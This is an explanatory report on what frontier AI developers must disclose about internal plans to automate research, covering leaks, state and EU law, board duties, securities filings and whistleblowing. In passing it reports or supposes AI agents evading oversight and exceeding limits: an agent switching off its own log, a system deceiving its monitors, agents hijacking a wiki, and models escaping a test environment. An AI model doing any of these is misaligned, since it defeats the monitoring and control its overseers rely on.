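Leaks can also make a conversation look like a plan. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. He was describing ideas the industry had discussed, and the report is not evidence that OpenAI intends to carry out that proposal.

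The same month, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, none of which it considers inevitable, and that Anthropic declined to comment. A responsible company should plan for disasters, but the public may still have a strong interest in knowing that executives expect one, particularly if they sound more relaxed elsewhere.

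### Plans that companies announced

The argument over whom to tell about AI progress began before Anthropic existed. According to To Vima, Brockman argued at a San Francisco group house in early 2016 that AI developers needed to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy concerned with AI risk, doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions. Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive subjects, such as how fast AI was progressing.

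OpenAI has since announced its most important research goals in public. When Altman announced the March 2028 goal in October 2025, he also set September 2026 as the target for the research intern. He admitted that the company might fail completely at these goals, but said that being open about them was in the public interest because of their potential impact. The goals had been internal targets, and publishing them with dates let outsiders check whether OpenAI met them. When the first date arrived, OpenAI published the account of its progress.

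That account appeared on 6 September 2026, the same day as an essay on the subject by OpenAI's chief scientist. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the account used the abbreviation "RSI", for recursive self-improvement, without explaining it. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI argues that the public needs to know not only about specific risks and incidents but also about how AI is driving research inside the companies. Fortune's story about the German wiki came out the next day. OpenAI had been open about an ambition while staying silent for months about an incident, so a company's openness about one subject is a poor guide to whether it is withholding information about another.

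Anthropic has likewise published internal figures that outsiders could not have collected. It reported that its engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Even so, TIME called a report on how companies are trying to build self-improving AI a "rare look" when it covered the report in October (Perrigo, 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*).

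### Why known cases can't show how common concealment is

The known cases include only plans that came out. If companies have hidden N plans and each has a probability p of coming out, the expected number of known cases is N × p. Five known cases could mean ten hidden plans with a 50% chance of exposure each, or 500 with a 1% chance. Estimating N from the number of known cases therefore requires an independent estimate of p.

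Secrets are more likely to come out if they anger employees, involve many people or harm someone outside the company. OpenAI may appear often here because its secrets are easier to find, even if it has no more of them than other companies. It has a bitter lawsuit with a founder, former leaders at a rival company and reporters writing books about it. The countries plan took more than eight years to reach the public in detail, and at that pace a plan from 2026 might not emerge until the mid-2030s.

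News coverage can also make companies seem more secretive than they are. Reporters have little reason to write about the many plans that companies disclosed promptly. A strange idea from a brainstorming session makes a better story than an ordinary decision, but counting every such idea as a hidden plan would exaggerate the problem.

The cases below show that companies sometimes withhold important facts and that these facts can come out in several ways. They are little help in estimating how often companies withhold them. For that, investigators would need to choose companies and decisions without knowing which ones had caused a scandal, then compare internal records with what each audience was told at the time. No hidden plan to automate AI research is known, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

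| Case | What was withheld, and from whom | For how long | How it came out | What followed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Google's military AI work, from the public and most staff | About six months | Employees and the press | Protest; Google let the contract lapse | Concealment documented in emails |
| Dragonfly | A censored search engine, from the public and most staff | Over a year | Leaked documents | Protest; Google ended the project | Secrecy documented; closeness to launch disputed |
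| Countries plan | A proposal to fund OpenAI through access to AGI, from the public and governments | Over eight years | Former employees, documents and the press | OpenAI had already dropped it; it disputes the accounts | Discussion admitted; seriousness disputed |
| "Less open" email | Founders' expectation of sharing less science, from the public | Eight years | OpenAI's response to a lawsuit | Both sides used the early emails in their dispute | Email authentic; not proof of a company decision |
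| German wiki | A hijacking by OpenAI's agents, from the public | Reportedly months | Independent researchers | OpenAI conceded it needs clearer disclosure standards | Delay reported; motive unknown |
| OpenAI's research goals | The targets were public; many details were not | Not applicable | Company announcement | OpenAI reported meeting the first goal | Openly announced |

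## What must companies tell governments and the public about internal AI work?

As of December 2026, California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to provide risk assessments, reports on individual models and accounts of incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three state laws requires a company to disclose a plan to hand its research over to AI agents. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest, but its most detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market.

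### California's SB 53

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts companies by computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

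Only large developers have to publish a safety framework or report on internal risks, and whether a developer counts as large depends partly on its revenue. A company that keeps its models to itself may be exempt because it may have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a model well above the computing threshold without having to send the state any summary of its internal risks.

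Almost every duty in the law depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

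- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition covers internal systems because it includes the word "use". But it is limited to single incidents, so it doesn't cover a general speeding up of AI research or a gradual shift of power towards a few executives. Larkfield could assess its December plan, honestly conclude that unsupervised experiments are very unlikely to kill 50 people, and have little to report.

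A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company secures the weights of unreleased models, and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company picks its own risk thresholds and safeguards but must follow them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

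This could expose some plans. If Larkfield's framework promised that a person would approve every training experiment, the company would have to publish a change to the framework or break the law in December. If the framework never mentioned approval, Larkfield could drop that step without telling anyone.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing, which does not need the office's agreement. The requirement covers only assessments the company has made, so it does not apply to a decision that nobody has assessed yet.

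Transparency reports are public, but the law requires them only for deployed models, which it defines as those made available to a third party. A model used only inside the company doesn't need one. The report lists basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments and of how far third-party evaluators took part.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once it has occurred.

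Only one kind of critical safety incident requires no harm, and it occurs when a model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count. When Larkfield's agent switched off its own log in June, the company would have had to decide whether the agent was deceiving anyone and whether the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Both questions leave plenty of room for a company that would rather not file a report to answer no.

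Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under federal law, plans can be trade secrets, so a company could sometimes redact a plan it had written into its framework.

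SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, too. It doesn't cover ordinary lies about research strategy. If Larkfield falsely told reporters that humans would keep approving every experiment, the state would have to show that human approval was part of how the company managed catastrophic risk to prove a violation.

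Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this fine. The law also protects some employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so.

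### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

Several differences favour the regulator. The Assembly text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to report every three months to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to another schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, so the office will know which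 companies to watch. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

Illinois has adopted many of the same provisions in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to a timeline by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Companies must start reporting incidents in January 2027 but have until 2028 to publish a framework. The duty to summarise internal risks has no separate start date, so it presumably also begins in January 2027.

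Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights the law's yearly independent audits, which start in 2028 and are not required in California or New York. To check compliance with the law, auditors will see unredacted versions of the documents that companies publish and any other material they reasonably need. An auditor at Larkfield would check whether the company followed its framework and sent its summaries. The auditor could learn of the December plan but would have no duty to judge it. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report.

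The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the resulting duties, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing the risks, and reporting serious incidents. Article 52 of the Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or after the company learns that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends, and long before release. The Commission learns from it that a powerful model exists or is coming, but not what the company plans to use it for.

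Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can follow the code or show that they comply with the EU AI Act in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model before placing it on the market. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

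The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, seek access to models and order recalls, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large developer could therefore face far greater penalties under the Act than under the state laws.

| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom | When | Does the public see it? |
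|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | Everyone, on the company's website | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| All three states | Frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Transparency report on a model | Everyone, on the company's website | At or before release | Yes, with redactions |
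| All three states | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's new office; Illinois's emergency management agency | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | Only anonymous, combined information |
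| New York and Illinois | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | The state's AI office or agency; also the attorney general in Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | Only anonymous, combined information |
| New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Owners and contacts | The state's AI office or agency | Every two years in New York; yearly in Illinois | Only a list of the companies |
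| Illinois from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit report | The public, the agency and the attorney general | Yearly, within 30 days of receiving it | Yes, with redactions |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Notice that a model meets the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks | Only a list of the models |
| EU code | Companies that sign | Safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of confirming it | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
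| EU code | Companies that sign | Model Report, including expected use | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office | Two days for critical infrastructure; five for a cybersecurity breach | Not automatically |

### Risks and incidents, but not plans

California's law takes only limited account of a company's intentions. A business counts as a frontier developer if it has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold. The company must state the model's intended uses in a transparency report, but only when it releases the model. The law does not require it to describe beforehand how it intends to use the model internally. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively,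 so a careful developer would have internal records of such a decision, but it does not have to send them to anyone in advance.

New York's law has the same gap, but the new office might be able to close it. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, and the statute's examples include "sharing plans and protocols". The legislature did not define this phrase, which could mean that companies would share their plans or could refer to plans for sharing information, perhaps after an incident. If the office used it to demand plans for automating research, a company could reasonably challenge the rule in court. Illinois's law has no similar provision for its agency.

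The EU code goes further. Measure 7.1, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires a Model Report to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. When they reassess their frameworks, they must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.

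The code also sensibly allows for changes of plan, because signatories recognise that information about future business activities is subject to change. If Larkfield signed the code, the company would struggle to describe its model's expected use truthfully without mentioning that agents would soon be running experiments.

But the report covers one model at a time and is due when that model goes on the market, so Larkfield could carry out its whole plan with a model it had not yet released. Charnock and colleagues also note that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what information about internal deployment a company should disclose. Larkfield might satisfy Measure 7.1 by writing "We expect to use this model for AI research," without revealing that nobody would approve the research.

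Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace such gaps to laws that treat AI as a product to be checked before it is sold. An internal AI system may have no comparable point at which to check it. A few researchers try it, more people start to depend on it, and it gains permissions. California and New York require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside, but neither defines the word, which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Larkfield could argue that use by forty engineers is a pilot project and therefore not extensive.

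Internal systems can also change faster than companies report on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily in February, giving it new tools and training it on company data. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change met the company's own test for a new disclosure. The EU code handles this better because it requires companies to reassess models after certain changes, such as giving them access to more tools, though the company still judges whether a change is material.

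Officials also cannot independently check what companies tell them. State offices get summaries without the underlying test results. Customers and outside researchers can find problems in a public product, but an internal system has no outside users to do this. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which a regulator needs to know that a system exists before it can ask the right questions about it. New York's register will identify the companies but not the systems they use. Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper wrote, and from 2028 the audits there should help with verification.

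Defenders of the state laws can fairly reply that legislators wanted to prevent catastrophes, not to supervise business strategy, and that a foreseeable risk is by definition one a company should consider in advance. A competent assessment of Larkfield's agents would therefore have to cover the permissions they will have in December. This argument works if the company looks far enough ahead, but none of the state laws specifies how far. An assessment in April could cover only what the agents do in April, and the summary sent to the state would still be accurate.

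Kwon and Casper suggest basing reporting duties on what a system does. A company might have to report once it relies on the system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. They concede that regulators would struggle to verify this. A threshold for the total computing power used to run the system would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Either approach could reveal a plan soon after the company acted on it, but not necessarily before.

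### Does the EU exempt internal research?

Companies and regulators could disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal testing. If testing is exempt, the Act might not apply until a company has finished the most dangerous part of its work. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment.

The case for an exemption rests partly on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) likewise excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The preamble adds that duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. There is also a practical argument, since Europe presumably wants companies to test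 dangerous capabilities in-house, and they might do less of it if every experiment created new legal duties.

Kwon and Casper argue against a broad exemption. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for a company's "own use". They argue that a system is therefore in service once staff use it for real work, and that Article 2(8) exempts only what came before. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. They think this exemption covers work such as building a deliberately flawed model to study its behavior, but not using AI to develop commercial models faster.

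The Act, however, applies to general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, and an internal model is not on the market in any ordinary sense. Kwon and Casper rely on a passage in the preamble under which a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting a model to code, tools and computing clusters would usually meet both conditions. Under the same part of the preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which weakens the argument that models used only for internal processes are exempt.

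The exemption in Article 2(8) looks strongest for a model that has only run in a closed test, and weakest for one that has written the company's code for months. An escape from a test is harder to classify. The article does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but a developer could argue that it intended a simulation and the agents left it by accident.

Even on Kwon and Casper's reading, the system has to be in service in the EU. A company that used it only in its California offices could argue that the Act did not apply yet. The code's measures cover a model's whole life, including development, but only for models that the Act already covers, so they don't resolve whether the Act applies in that case. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper described the key boundaries as untested.

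### When would each authority find out?

Suppose Larkfield starts using a new system on 2 January 2027 to run its experiments and releases the system on 1 October. It sends risk summaries to all three states on the first day of each quarter, so its latest summary to California went out on 1 January, the day before it started using the system.

The state offices would first hear about the system on 1 April, 89 days after it entered use, if Larkfield has finished a risk assessment by then. If Larkfield finishes on 2 April, they could hear as late as 1 July, 180 days after the system entered use. In either case, the summary would describe catastrophic risk but might not mention that people had stopped approving experiments.

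An incident could force Larkfield to disclose the system earlier. If the system deceived its monitors on 10 February, and Larkfield realised that day that this met the legal definition of an incident, it would have to tell New York and Illinois by 13 February and California by 25 February. Without a reportable incident, the three states would not learn of the system until April.

The European Commission could be the first or last authority to learn of the model, depending on whether the Act covers it during development. If it does, Larkfield would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training would cross the threshold, probably in 2026. If the research exemption applies, the Commission might learn nothing until Larkfield prepares for release. In either case, the AI Office would receive the Model Report by 1 October, and the public would see the American transparency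 report that day, 272 days after the system entered use.

The delay matters more if AI progress speeds up. At twice the former pace, the 89 days before the April summary would contain as much progress as 178 days used to. If algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year, they would improve by about 71% in those 89 days, up from about 31% at the old pace (3^(89/365) ≈ 1.31). If the summary slipped to July, it would arrive after nearly a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

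This example is close to the worst case for a company that reports on time. A system that entered use at a random point in the quarter would wait about 45 days on average before appearing in a summary. The doubling is an estimate for one company, Anthropic, on well-specified tasks. If development did double in speed, regulators would need summaries about every six weeks to keep the amount of unseen progress constant.

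### Federal law and the bills in Congress

No federal statute requires frontier developers to report how they use AI internally or whether they plan to automate their research. General laws still apply, including the rules against misleading investors. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report ongoing or planned training of very powerful models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the states later adopted. The order covered plans to train a model, but not plans to let the model do research. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

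Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar them from deploying a model unless they comply. The department would assess dangers such as scheming and loss of control, which could arise well before release.

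Kwon and Casper found a serious weakness in the bill. It defines deployment as releasing a model outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment would not affect a system that stayed inside the company. The developer would still have to hand over material on request, but officials would need to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could ignore this duty for years unless a whistleblower came forward or the company released the model. The bill would give officials much deeper access than any state law does, but it would not give them routine notice of internal plans.

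On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard if officials had just begun to investigate the danger. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

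The wording of any federal override would affect what companies must report about internal AI work. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. All three states let companies meet incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognises one. If Congress overrode the rest of these laws without replacing the three-month summaries, officials would lose the only regular reports on internal AI risk that any American law requires.

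## What must leaders tell their boards, shareholders and staff?

Directors have a legal right to see almost any company record. Shareholders of a listed company have a right to important facts at certain times, and employees have very little right to hear about plans. Most of these rules predate the AI laws and apply whether or not a plan could cause a catastrophe. But directors and employees usually have to know what to ask for, and executives decide most of what people are told when they don't ask.

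### What directors can see and what they must watch

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Delaware law lets a director inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that refuses has to convince a court that the purpose is improper. A Larkfield director could therefore demand records showing which experiments agents may launch without approval. But the directors have heard only that "automation" will speed up research, so they have little reason to ask. If the March decision exists only in a conversation between two people, there may also be no record to inspect.

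Directors also have a duty to watch for serious risks. Under a doctrine that began with the Delaware case *Caremark* (1996), they act in bad faith if they make no effort to set up a system for hearing about such risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Directors who try and fail are normally not liable. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, a company whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety.

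In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that senior officers share this duty and must pass serious warnings upwards. Larkfield's head of research could therefore breach that duty by hiding evidence of a grave danger from the board, even if no director had asked about it.

It is less clear that the duty covers the December plan itself. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to companies that broke the law, and they hesitate to punish directors for misjudging business risks. In 2009, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the danger from subprime mortgages. No law requires a person to approve Larkfield's experiments, so the company could call the plan a business decision. SB 53 weakens that defence a little, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework breaks the law. A board with no way to tell whether the company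 follows its framework looks more like Blue Bell's.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Directors can therefore slow a project down for safety with less fear of a lawsuit.

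Being a public benefit corporation does much less for openness. Delaware requires these companies to report to shareholders on their public purpose only once every two years, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

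### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the directors of the business and has a Safety and Security Committee. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee oversees safety in development and deployment. It can require new safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

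The committee's most clearly defined power thus applies at release, when a plan for internal use may be long under way. Members who suspect such a plan can ask about it earlier, but staff may not be able to alert them directly. Under the whistleblowing policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, the Compliance team reviews employees' safety concerns and decides whether to pass them to the committee.

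Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven founders, through a company they own, hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

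Anthropic's Trust can choose directors without knowing what executives intend. According to the company's 2023 description, the Trust had a right to be notified of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Handing research to AI agents might qualify, but executives would presumably decide first whether it did. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the president, chairs it. Even if the directors chosen by the Trust are entirely independent, they can still depend on these two executives for most of what they know about the company.

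### What OpenAI's directors did not know in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman hadn't told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes.

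Keach Hagey reported examples of the last complaint in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. In late 2022, Altman claimed that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that only one had been approved. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. No one told OpenAI's directors about this test during a six-hour meeting, but an employee told one of them in the hallway afterwards.

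Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It did not find that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had caused it. The firm concluded that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it to. It also found that the directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish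 the full findings, so outsiders can't check Toner's examples against them.

The ChatGPT complaint is probably the weakest of these. The model was old, few people expected the release to matter much, and an executive could honestly have thought it too minor to mention. The safety approvals are more serious if Hagey's account is right, because directors need accurate information about safety checks to judge whether a release is safe. Directors were able to check the approvals by asking for documents, but they learned of the Indian test only through a chance meeting.

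The directors also told investors and staff very little. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public. Staff asked for specific reasons and did not get them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

### When a plan matters to investors

In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Materiality is harder to judge for plans, because they may never be carried out. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a manufacturer that had publicly denied being in merger talks while they were under way. The company argued that such talks become material only once the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected that argument and told judges to weigh both how likely an event is and how much it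 would matter.

Suppose Larkfield is worth $100 billion, and its leaders think the December plan has a 20% chance of doubling that. The expected gain is 0.2 × $100 billion = $20 billion. That is a fifth of the company's value, and an investor would surely want to know about it. At a company worth $3 trillion, the same expected gain would be less than 1% of its value. Courts don't apply this calculation as a formula, but it helps explain why a plan could be material at a company that works only on AI and immaterial at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

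A company does not have to disclose every material fact, as the *Macquarie* case showed. Listed companies must disclose information at particular times, mainly in annual and quarterly reports and after certain major events. A company going public must also file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes its business and main risks.

A private company files no such reports. Its investors get whatever information they negotiated for, so a large investor might have a seat on the board while a small one learns almost nothing. The company still isn't allowed to mislead people who buy its shares. If Larkfield is private, it can tell investors that computing costs will rise without mentioning the agents, unless leaving them out would make the statement misleading.

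### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is to have AI systems build their successors, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That makes the filing one of the clearest statements by any frontier developer that it intends to automate AI research. The securities regulator publishes registration statements, so employees, officials and competitors could read this one along with investors.

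Anthropic's account of its own speed then changed twice in 15 days. The account concerned a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would. In that second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

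Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It also wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November, it admitted that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in time in the past, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
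- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It removed the sentence about current models.

The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic wrote in the safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Basing the decision on expectations is sensible for safety, because test results arrive only after the research that produced them, but it also makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic didn't name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected or when, and it withheld forecasts from the public version of an assessment by METR.

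Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news, while prospective shareholders could read it in the prospectus. Securities law probably encouraged this disclosure. Federal law protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings, so a company going public has good reason to spell out its risks. But the public record doesn't show what prompted each change. Anthropic had a threshold to report on only because it had chosen to write one into its policy.

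Investors also learned something about the scale of the plan. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the 2 November version put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion. That figure covers serving customers as well as research, so investors can't use it to work out how much computing power the agents will get.

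Other frontier developers have filed too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially submitted preliminary paperwork in June, but the company doesn't appear to have published a registration statement by early December. Alphabet and Meta have filed regular reports for years, and Anthropic will have to do the same now that it is listed.

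### Reporting a concern inside the company

Employers have no general duty to tell staff about research plans. Employees may know about a plan because they are working on it, and the law deals more with where they can raise concerns.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses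 of wrongdoing.

At Larkfield, most of the forty engineers who know about the December plan write training code, so they might not qualify. A member of the safety team would qualify but may not know about the plan. Even someone who qualified and knew about it would have to connect unsupervised experiments to a specific danger of catastrophe.

Companies can offer more than the law requires. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), found OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish these policies. In January 2026, it noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs. Google DeepMind relies on Alphabet's code of conduct, while Meta has a code of conduct and a reporting line, according to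 *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI told the institute that it kept its policy private because the policy applies only to its own employees (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

| Company | What it has published | Scope | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports? | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
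| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct and AI safety; all staff and contractors | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Yes, with replies | Compliance may escalate; no appeal described |
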